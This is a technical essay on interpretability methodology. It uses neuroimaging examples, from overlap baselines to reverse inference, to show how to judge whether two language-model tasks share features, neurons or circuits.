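An error in *N* also distorts any significance test. If 16,384 features are available, the number shared by two random lists of 500 has a standard deviation of about 4, so an overlap of 250 would be about 62 standard deviations above chance. If only 1,000 are available, two random lists of 500 would share 250 features on average.

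Counting only the features that are ever active improves the estimate, but it still treats them as equally likely to appear in a list. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* found that a minority of features in an ordinary TopK autoencoder were active often and the majority rarely, although nearly every feature was active at least once in a million tokens. When the same features are likely to appear in both lists, the expected overlap is higher than *ab*/*N*. A better baseline is the overlap between random lists, drawn so that each feature's chance of selection matches how often it is active on ordinary text.

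*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related control for a different comparison, which tests whether two features from different SAEs are active on the same inputs. For each feature, it draws 20 random sets of inputs, each as large as the set on which the feature is active. Many features of the new SAE had no close match in the old one, but the control showed that this was partly because those features were rarely active.

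### Messages between agents

The number of available features matters a great deal in a real example from Wu and Zhu (2026), *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. They studied two vision-language models that send each other arrays of numbers instead of words. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on these messages and listed the features active in each of nine sets of test questions covering mathematics, science, medicine and programming. The mean Jaccard index over the 36 pairs of sets was 0.906.

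Only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active. Two random lists of 47 features from those 50 have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.89, and for lists of 48 it is about 0.92. Any two lists of 47 must share at least 44 features, so their index can't be lower than 0.88. Lists of this length are plausible here, since 47 features were active in a single batch of 50 messages.

Dictionary size would be a poor choice for *N* in any case. Wu and Zhu also trained SAEs with 64 to 4,096 features, and the number of active features stayed between 48 and 50. For two lists of 47 features, a chance level based on dictionary size would fall from 0.58 to 0.006 over that range, even though the messages were the same.

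Wu and Zhu warn that the similarities "may be inflated by set saturation and unequal sample counts". Saturation occurs because a task's list includes every feature active in any of its messages. The tasks had between 90 and 1,800 messages each. A feature active in one message out of 200 has a 36 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 90 messages, but is almost certain to appear in 1,800. The similarities also did not follow subject matter. The lowest, 0.878, was between two sets of mathematics problems, and the highest, 0.922, was between mathematics and programming. Wu and Zhu call for comparisons with null models of matching size and for similarity measures that account for how often each feature is active.

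### Features that are active on almost any text

An SAE is supposed to leave most features at zero, but some are active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports dense features that track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from words like "the" and "in". Some affect how certain the model is about the next token, and some favour next tokens that begin with a particular letter. At a layer near the end of the model, 21 dense features favoured tokens by their first letter. These were about a fifth of the dense features at that layer, which implies a total of roughly a hundred.

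These features don't seem to be accidents of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense features occupied and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense features. A dense feature on both lists may therefore contribute to the model's computation in both tasks. But if it contributes in the same way on nearly all text, we learn nothing specific about those two tasks from finding it on both lists.

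Even a modest number of dense features can raise the overlap considerably. Suppose that two lists of 500 features each contain the same 100 dense features and 400 others chosen at random from the rest of a 16,384-feature dictionary. The lists will share about 110 features and have a Jaccard index of 0.12, eight times the level for random lists. Some activity rules make this more likely. For example, if a feature counts as active when it is above zero at any token of a prompt, one that is active on 30 per cent of tokens will almost certainly count in a 20-token prompt. Comparing each task with a control condition removes features that are equally active in both, provided that the control text resembles the task text.

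### Common formats and answer types

Two tasks can also share features because their prompts look alike. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to be associated with reasoning in Gemma 3 4B and other settings. It found that particular tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of them, and it identified no genuine reasoning features. A feature that responds to the word "therefore" could be active in two reasoning tasks that share no reasoning step. The study ranked features in three ways and obtained similar lists, so agreement between selection methods does not rule out this problem.

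The overlap between copying and labelling in Hoang and colleagues' study could have a similar explanation. Random lists of five and nine features from a dictionary of about 65,000 would share 0.0007 features on average, so random selection can't explain the four shared features. But both tasks use random words and call for a one-token answer. A feature that responds to strings of unrelated words, or one that is active whenever a one-token answer is due, could pass the 90 per cent rule in both tasks.

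A third task could test this by keeping the same strings of random words and the one-token answer but having the model do something else, such as count the words. If the four features were active on that task too, they would probably have more to do with the format than with anything specific to copying and labelling.

### Lists of unequal length

The same threshold can produce lists of very different lengths. When Hoang and colleagues used an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty, their threshold selected 5 features for copying, 25 for labelling and 78 for a task about made-up rules such as "every storpist is a stopin". Even if all 5 copying features were among those 78, the Jaccard index for the two tasks would be only 0.06.

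Dividing the number of shared features by the length of one list creates the opposite problem. The share expected by chance is *b*/*N*, so it rises with the length of the other list. If 500 of 16,384 features pass B's threshold, about 3 per cent of A's features are expected to be on B's list by chance. If 4,000 pass, the expected share is about 24 per cent.

Brain imaging researchers deal with this by volume matching, or adjusting thresholds until the active areas are the same size. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) combined 697 studies of imagined movement, actual movement and working memory. Of the voxels active in imagined movement, 60 per cent were also active in working memory, but only 28 per cent in actual movement. This seemed to show that imagining a movement has much more in common with working memory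 than with moving.

But the working-memory map was about 2.5 times as large as the movement map, with 27,724 voxels against 11,229. This may be because it drew on 492 experiments rather than 107, and more data can bring weaker effects above the threshold. The researchers raised the thresholds of the larger maps until all three contained about 11,200 voxels. The overlap with imagined movement was then 36 per cent for working memory and 32 per cent for movement, a difference they describe as "relatively modest". In 4 of the 16 brain areas they examined, including the ventral premotor cortex, matching the map sizes changed which of the two activities overlapped more with imagined movement.

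For language models, the simplest equivalent is to take the same number of top-ranked features for each task, although some of them may hardly respond to it. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of features shows whether the result depends on the cut-off.

### Simulated null maps

The formula for random sets gives the average overlap, but the variation around that average depends on whether units enter a list independently. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, so active voxels form clumps. Two randomly placed clumps usually don't overlap, but when they do, they share many voxels. Large overlaps are therefore more common than they would be if voxels were active independently, even though the average overlap is the same.

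In *Network-specific sex differentiation of intrinsic brain function in males with autism*, Floris, Lai and colleagues (2018) tested whether brain differences associated with autism in males occur in the same places as typical differences between the sexes. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they generated 5,000 pairs of random maps, smoothed them to match the real ones, and calculated the overlap of each pair at 500 thresholds. They accepted a real overlap only if it was above the 99.5th percentile of the simulated overlaps at 70 per cent or more of the thresholds. The overlaps that passed covered, on average, between 13 and 31 per cent of the autism-related voxels, depending on the measure of brain activity.

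Features have no such spatial arrangement, but they can still be correlated. Suppose the 16,384 features come in groups of ten that always appear in a list together. Two random lists of 500 would still share about 15 features on average, but the standard deviation would rise from 4 to 12. An overlap of 30 features would then be unremarkable, although it would be almost four standard deviations above the average if the features were independent.

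This problem probably also affects the units of the residual stream. Since layers only add to the stream, an entry that responds strongly at one layer may well respond at the next. A null model that shuffles each unit separately breaks up these runs and so understates how much chance overlap varies. A better null model would keep each entry's values across the layers together when shuffling.

### The dead salmon and the randomized network

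A more general way to find a baseline is to run the whole analysis on something that can't have the process in question. Bennett, Baird and colleagues used a dead salmon in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put it in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. They then compared the photographs with rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and no correction for the number of voxels. They found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column. Both disappeared after correction, even at much more lenient thresholds. In the five journals they surveyed, between 25 and 40 per cent of the relevant studies from 2008 had reported uncorrected results.

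*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. A researcher takes a network with the same architecture but random weights, runs the same analysis on it, and repeats this for *B* random networks. If *T* measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. The paper applied this test to probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing, but they were indistinguishable at every layer from probes on 100 randomized versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the randomized networks only in the middle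 layers.

Random networks do well because they preserve much of their input. A review that contains the word "awful" still produces different activations from one that doesn't, even if the weights are random. In a test with place names, the paper kept a model's trained word vectors and randomized only its later processing. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in geographical coordinates. By the final layers, the fully trained model did better than the randomized one, but only part of the geographical information came from the processing in those layers.

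The same procedure works for overlap, with *T* as the Jaccard index. Two tasks whose prompts share many words will produce similar activations in a random network, so their feature lists may overlap there too. If the trained model's overlap is no greater, it can be explained without assuming that the tasks share anything learned. A greater overlap is still not evidence of a shared operation, because training also produces dense features and features that recognise prompt formats, which a random network would not reproduce. A control task with the same format tests for these more directly. The paper also suggests other null models, such as shuffled labels, partly trained models and networks with only one randomized block, but warns that several incompatible explanations may remain after comparison with all of them.

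### Grammatical agreement in seven models

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study of grammatical agreement is a good example of how much controls can establish, because it includes several. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the researchers listed the top 1 per cent of units in each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They first checked that the lists were stable by making a separate list from each half of the sentence pairs. For each phenomenon, the two lists shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, whereas random lists of this length would share 1 per cent.

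For their shuffled-label control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The lists from the two halves of these data shared 1.03 per cent of their units, almost exactly the chance level, so the method is unlikely to be picking the same highly variable units in every comparison. But the control tests consistency within one artificial phenomenon, so it doesn't show how much two real phenomena would overlap if they shared no mechanism.

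Overlap between different phenomena ranged from 0.05 to 86 per cent. Phenomena of the same agreement type shared on average 69 per cent of their units for determiner-noun agreement, 40 per cent for subject-verb agreement, and 23 per cent for pronoun-antecedent agreement. Between agreement types, the averages were 15 to 23 per cent, as mentioned earlier. Even the 6 to 8 per cent that agreement shared with other grammar is far above the 1 per cent expected by chance, which suggests that the lists tend to come from a limited pool of responsive units. Two lists that each contain 1 per cent of a model's units would share about 7 per cent of their members if both were drawn at random from the same 14 per cent of the model's units.

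The most informative control replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which kept the sentence grammatical but gave it a different and often odd meaning. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this somewhat lower figure to mean that the agreement units respond primarily to syntax. However, the figure is close to the lower end of the range of overlaps between agreement types, and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar. One possible explanation is that many of the shared units respond to any single word that doesn't fit its sentence.

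Agreement types overlap by only about 2 to 10 percentage points more than the word-substitution baseline. In Gemma-3-4B, that would be roughly 17 to 86 of the 870 units in a list. These units could be specific to agreement, but the substitution control can't establish that, because a wrong verb ending and an unusual noun differ in more ways than syntax and meaning. Other results favour a connection with grammar. Two tests of agreement between determiners and nouns shared 86 per cent of their units, even though one changed the noun and the other the determiner, so the units don't simply respond to a particular changed word. Lists from the main benchmark also overlapped more than expected by chance with lists from three other collections of sentences.

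The ablations provide some causal evidence, but only about each phenomenon separately. Setting a phenomenon's top 1 per cent of units to zero reduced accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Gemma. When the researchers replaced activity with an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones, so much of the difference disappeared.

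The results support the claim that agreement types overlap more with each other than with other grammar. They don't establish that the shared units carry out agreement, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test causally whether those units matter. A direct test would compare removing only the units shared by two agreement types with removing an equal number of unshared units from the same lists, measuring how much each removal harms both types of agreement and other grammatical tasks.

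## Whether the overlapping unit is one thing

Two tasks can share far more units than chance would predict even if each shared unit does something different in each task. A voxel in a brain scan contains many neurons, so two tasks may activate it through different groups of neurons while the scanner records the same kind of signal. Attention heads, MLP blocks and individual neurons raise a similar problem in language models. SAE features reduce this problem but have others.

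### Patterns within an overlapping region

In 2007 the neuroscientists Marius Peelen and Paul Downing proposed pattern analysis as a way to interpret overlapping activations. A conventional analysis measures how strongly a region responds, while pattern analysis compares how the response varies across the region's voxels. Groups of neurons are rarely spread evenly through the tissue, so if two tasks rely on different groups, some voxels should respond more to the first task and others more to the second.

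Suppose a region has four voxels, with responses of 3, 1, 3 and 1 in task A and 1, 3, 1 and 3 in task B. A conventional analysis shows complete overlap, because every voxel is active in both tasks and the average response is 2 in each, even though the correlation between the two patterns is −1.

Noise lowers correlations even when the underlying patterns are identical. To allow for this, researchers can split the data into halves and measure how well each task's pattern correlates with itself. If these correlations are *r_AA* and *r_BB*, and the correlation between the tasks is *r_AB*, a standard estimate of the correlation without noise is

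$$\rho_{AB} \approx \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

With *r_AA* = 0.6 and *r_BB* = 0.4, the denominator is 0.49. A measured correlation of 0.45 between the tasks would then mean the patterns are nearly the same (0.92), while 0.05 would mean they have little in common (0.10).

Similar patterns don't prove that two tasks use the same neurons, because two separate groups of neurons mixed evenly in every voxel would produce identical patterns. Different patterns are better evidence, but they show only that the tasks don't use exactly the same neurons to the same degree, so some neurons could still serve both.

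### Physical pain and social rejection

Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*, scanned 40 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. When participants looked at a photograph of their ex-partner and thought about the rejection, activity rose in the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which support the sensory side of pain. Physical pain activated the same areas in the same people. Using a database of over 500 published studies, the researchers estimated that activity at these locations indicated physical pain with a probability of up to 88 per cent. They concluded that rejection and pain "share a common somatosensory representation".

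Three years later, Woo, Koban and colleagues, including Kross, came to the opposite conclusion in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014). Sixty participants felt painful heat and harmless warmth, and on other trials looked at photographs of ex-partners and friends. The researchers trained one classifier to tell pain from warmth and another to tell ex-partners from friends. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of voxel activity, so its output depends on the pattern of activity as well as its overall strength. On people whose scans were not used in training, the classifiers were right 92 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively, but each performed at chance on the other's task.

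Woo and colleagues also found that the patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated within regions that many researchers believed to encode the unpleasantness of pain, such as the dorsal anterior cingulate. In scans of another 91 people at rest, the two patterns had different functional connections with other regions.

The separation may not be complete. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared the brain responses of 165 people in pain with several patterns from earlier research. The average correlation was 0.074 with a pattern for physical pain and 0.017 with one for social rejection. The second correlation is about a quarter as strong but reliably above zero, so pain and rejection may well share a small component, whose size the original overlap couldn't have shown. Other kinds of pain research have found similar separations.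 For instance, *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) distinguished feeling pain from seeing someone else in pain.

### Two systems in Broca's area

Broca's area, an overlapping region in the left frontal lobe, contains two separate sets of voxels. Researchers had long disagreed about whether it specializes in language or serves many kinds of demanding thought. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) looked for both kinds of tissue in 40 individuals. They treated voxels that responded more to sentences than to lists of non-words as candidates for language, and voxels that responded more to the non-words, which were harder to remember, as candidates for general-purpose processing.

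No voxel could be in both groups, because the researchers defined them by opposite contrasts. The evidence that the groups differ in function comes from six further tasks, including arithmetic, working memory and the suppression of automatic responses. Each task had an easy and a hard version and was performed by 13 to 16 people. In the front part of Broca's area, the language voxels responded more to sentences than to non-words, by 0.35 per cent of the signal. They did not respond significantly more to the hard version than to the easy one in any of the six tasks, and the largest difference was 0.08 per cent. The general-purpose voxels responded more to the hard version in all six tasks, in both the front and back parts of the area, and 11 of these 12 differences were significant.

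The language voxels in the back part were less selective. Their responses to harder verbal memory and to the Stroop task, in which people must suppress a habitual response, were both 0.28, almost as large as their response to language (0.32). Some of these voxels may therefore serve several functions, or they may contain neurons with different functions, mixed too finely for the scanner to separate.

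Averaging over people can make two neighbouring brain areas look like one. Their positions vary from person to person, even after software has fitted all the brains to a common template. Suppose that, at one location on the template, 12 of 20 people have language tissue and 8 have general-purpose tissue. Language tissue responds with a strength of 1 to sentences and 0 to arithmetic, and general-purpose tissue does the reverse. The average response is 0.6 to sentences and 0.4 to arithmetic, with t-statistics of about 5.3 and 3.6. The location easily passes the valid conjunction test, although nobody's tissue there responds to both.

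*The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, describes this effect in real data. If the same voxels are used for every participant, some won't respond to language in a given person, and some may belong to the neighbouring general-purpose network. This makes the area look less responsive to language and more responsive to working memory than it is. To avoid this, Fedorenko and colleagues located the voxels separately in each person and measured their responses in different data.

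### Superposition

A given neuron in a language model is the same neuron on every prompt, so there is no equivalent of the problem of misaligned brains. But a single neuron can still mix several features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles.

This works because high-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If ten other features are active at strength 1, they disturb the reading of a feature by about √(10/2304), or 0.07, which is small compared with the feature's strength of 1. With 2,304 other features active, the disturbance would be as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore depends on only a few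 features being active at a time.

If there are more features than neurons, and each feature has to activate at least one neuron, then some neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats polysemantic neurons as "a logical consequence of superposition". Single entries of the residual stream, such as the units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, can also respond to more than one feature. A model could use different directions for two types of agreement, both with a large component along the same entry, so shared entries don't establish that the two types share a feature.

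Heads and MLP blocks are much coarser units. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. If two tasks each used their own random set of 100 neurons in every block, they would share only about one neuron per block, but a list of the blocks each task used would show complete overlap.

### Circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested how much this matters by comparing circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of individual neurons. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard science questions.

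For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they made an altered version with a different answer. They then estimated how much the probability of the right answer would change if a given part of the model had the activity it had on the altered prompt. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in activity by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to it, but each calculates that sensitivity differently. The top 10 per cent of parts formed the circuit for that prompt, and parts that appeared in at least half of a task's prompt circuits formed the task circuit.

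To find out whether a circuit was specific to its task, they set its activity to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for A is

$$\mathrm{gap}_A = \Delta(A,A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta(A,B)$$

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own.

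| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, activity set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, activity set to an average | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

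Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but not very specific to the task. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When Li and Subramani compared the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, the index was only 0.23, so changing the method changed the circuit's components more than changing the task did.

Some of the overlap between tasks was almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits have about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two lists of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.85 or more. The published circuit sizes imply an average index of roughly 0.8 for the two Gemma models and 0.4 for the Llama and Qwen models. The 0.4 figure is a better guide to how much circuits overlap when the number of blocks doesn't make overlap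 unavoidable, and it is still far above the 0.05 or so expected from random lists.

Parts that belonged to only one task's circuit were not much more informative, because removing them usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy when its exclusive parts were removed, while the other tasks lost 25 per cent of theirs.

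The circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. This comparison is a rough counterpart to pattern analysis, because it looks inside the blocks that the tasks share. If those blocks did the same general-purpose work in every task, we would expect the circuits to share many neurons. But very few neurons recur even within a task, so the lack of overlap between tasks is weaker evidence against shared work than it seems. The ablation results are stronger evidence, because removing a task's own neurons did far more harm than removing another task's.

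Li and Subramani tested SAE features only on Gemma 2 2B, and the results were much the same as for neurons. The gap, measured here as a share of each task's normal accuracy, was 28.3 per cent for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and about zero for heads and blocks. Features were somewhat more consistent, with 17.3 per cent of a prompt's circuit in the task circuit, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons, but most of that difference came from the addition task.

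In the name-completion task, removing all 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing the top tenth of features for each prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the features that recur across prompts encode the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A list of features active on nearly every prompt of a task could therefore leave out the ones that produce the answer.

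### How features split

An SAE feature is more plausibly one thing than a whole MLP block is, but the boundaries between features depend on the SAE's dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that respond to a word's first letter in *A is for Absorption*, and found that one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and words that begin with a capital "L". This is an example of feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes two or more in a larger one.

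Suppose a model has to give the first letter of ordinary nouns (*lamp*, *lemon*, *ladder*) in task A and of names (*London*, *Laura*, *Lisbon*) in task B. Counting only the features for first letters, two dictionaries give opposite results:

| Dictionary | Active in task A | Active in task B | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | "starts with L" | "starts with L" | 1 |
| Larger | "starts with lowercase l" | "starts with capital L" | 0 |

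The model and its activations are the same in both rows. Neither dictionary is wrong, and Chanin and colleagues note that either division may be more useful depending on the context. So there may be no answer to whether two tasks use "the same feature" until the researcher decides how finely to divide features.

Splitting a feature changes the overlap less when the lists are longer. If two tasks each have five features and share four, the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. If two of the shared features each split into one feature active only in task A and another active only in task B, the index falls to 2/8, or 0.25. But if one of the four splits into two features that are both active in both tasks, the index rises slightly, to 5/7, or 0.71. The effect of a larger dictionary therefore depends on whether the new splits separate the tasks.

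Dictionary size doesn't always matter in practice. Li and Subramani repeated part of their feature analysis on three tasks with dictionaries four times as large. The share of a prompt's circuit that recurred across the task stayed the same for two tasks and fell slightly for addition. This measures consistency within a task, so it doesn't show how much a larger dictionary would change the overlap between tasks.

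### How features absorb one another

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. One feature that Chanin and colleagues studied seemed to respond to words that start with "s", but it was silent on "short". A feature for spellings of "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on that word, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter.

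The researchers confirmed this by ablation. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they took out the part of the feature that pointed along "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions *u* and *v* of length 1, at right angles to each other, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each must activate both, at a cost of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. It could instead learn a single combined direction for the word "short":

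$$u + v = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{cost} = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

When one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", training can favour a general feature that fails to activate in some cases where it applies, because the reconstruction is just as accurate and the sparsity penalty is lower. In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs for language models and found absorption in every one. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAEs did not eliminate it.

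Absorption can hide overlap. If the S-words in task A are mostly "short" and those in task B are mostly other words, the tasks may share no first-letter feature, even though the model represents the letter along the same direction in both. A linear probe for that direction would detect the letter in both tasks, and in Chanin and colleagues' tests no SAE feature matched the probes at identifying first letters.

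### When dictionaries differ between runs

Even two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can learn different features. Training starts from random weights, and several sets of features may reconstruct the activations about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each on part of Llama 3 8B, and found that only about 30 per cent of features were shared across random seeds.

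A single overlap figure reflects the dictionary as well as the tasks, which is why Hoang and colleagues' overlaps could fall so sharply with a different type of SAE. The figure is still meaningful, because a comparison of two tasks normally uses one dictionary for both. Repeating the analysis with SAEs of different seeds and sizes would show how much the overlap depends on those choices. An overlap that persists across them is more likely to reflect the model.

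### Are neurons already clean?

Much of the case for SAEs rests on the belief that neurons are too mixed to interpret, which recent work disputes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

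Cammarata, who helped establish the older view at OpenAI, argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalization for arbitrary mixing. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its inputs would look unrelated to someone who saw them only at the end of training. Cammarata says the percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count separately. That choice could determine whether a study finds overlap between languages.

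*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, grouped neurons' activity by the other components that drive it and use it. In the one model tested, most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic. The descriptions worked best for strong activations. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A study that counts any activation above zero may therefore find overlap mostly in activity that has little effect on the model's predictions.

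A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still look like one thing if it has the same effect on the output in each case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

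That figure doesn't quite settle whether the overlapping unit is one thing. A neuron could contribute one concept in task A and another in task B without ever contributing both at once. The sign of its activity can also matter, since a neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when its activity is positive and subtracts the same vector when its activity is negative. If a researcher compared only the size of the activity, two tasks that use a neuron with opposite signs would appear to share it.

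The new results nevertheless make neurons a serious alternative to SAE features. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change with the seed or size of a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and used them to trace circuits. But a sparse basis can still involve many neurons. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These figures measure how many neurons a model needs, so they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job.

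A high proportion of single-purpose neurons in a model also doesn't guarantee the same proportion among the neurons that two tasks share, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs has more ways of being shared. Suppose that 3 per cent of a model's 10,000 neurons have two unrelated jobs, and that two unrelated tasks have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing any given neuron with one job and a 1 in 50 chance of sharing any given neuron with two. We would then expect the tasks to share about ten neurons with one job and six with two. More than a third of the shared neurons would have two jobs, so researchers need to examine the shared neurons in both tasks before relying on an average for the model.

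## Reverse inference from an active feature to a process

Even if a feature that is active in two tasks has only one job in the model, a researcher has to name that job to say what the tasks share, and the name usually comes from the feature's label. For example, if a feature labelled "deception" is active while a model writes a sales pitch and while it plays a bluffing game, a researcher might conclude that the model is deceiving someone in both. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, which means concluding that a process is taking place because a unit associated with it is active.

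### Poldrack's argument

Most imaging experiments go in the other direction, recording which brain areas become active while people carry out a process. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 primer on another imaging method, uses the amygdala to show why the direction matters. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention. Amygdala activity alone therefore doesn't show that a person is afraid.

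*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) described an "epidemic" of reverse inference in imaging papers. One study had found activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, when people punished cheats in an economic game, and inferred that punishing them was rewarding. Another found more striatal activity in rats during suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". These inferences would be deductively valid only if only reward activated the striatum.

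An invalid deduction can still provide evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much:

$$P(\text{process}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{process})\,P(\text{process}) + P(\text{active}\mid\text{no process})\,P(\text{no process})}$$

The probability that a mental process occurred, given that a brain area was active, depends on how often the area is active when the process occurs (the hit rate), how often it is active when the process doesn't occur (the false-alarm rate), and how probable the process was before anyone looked at the scan (the prior). Experiments that test whether a process activates an area measure only the hit rate.

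Poldrack got all three from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how often a cube of tissue 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area was active in comparisons that involved language and in those that did not.

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 per cent). The ratio of the two rates, known as the Bayes factor, is 2.3, which by a common convention counts as weak evidence. If the prior probability that a comparison involved language is 50 per cent, activity in the area raises it to 69 per cent. But only 27 per cent of the comparisons in the database involved language. With that as the prior, the probability rises only to 45 per cent, which means that most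 of the comparisons that activated this famous language area did not involve language.

The Bayes factor also fell as the area grew, from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, presumably because a larger cube includes more tissue with other functions. Researchers often mean an area larger than Poldrack's 20-millimetre cube when they refer to Broca's area.

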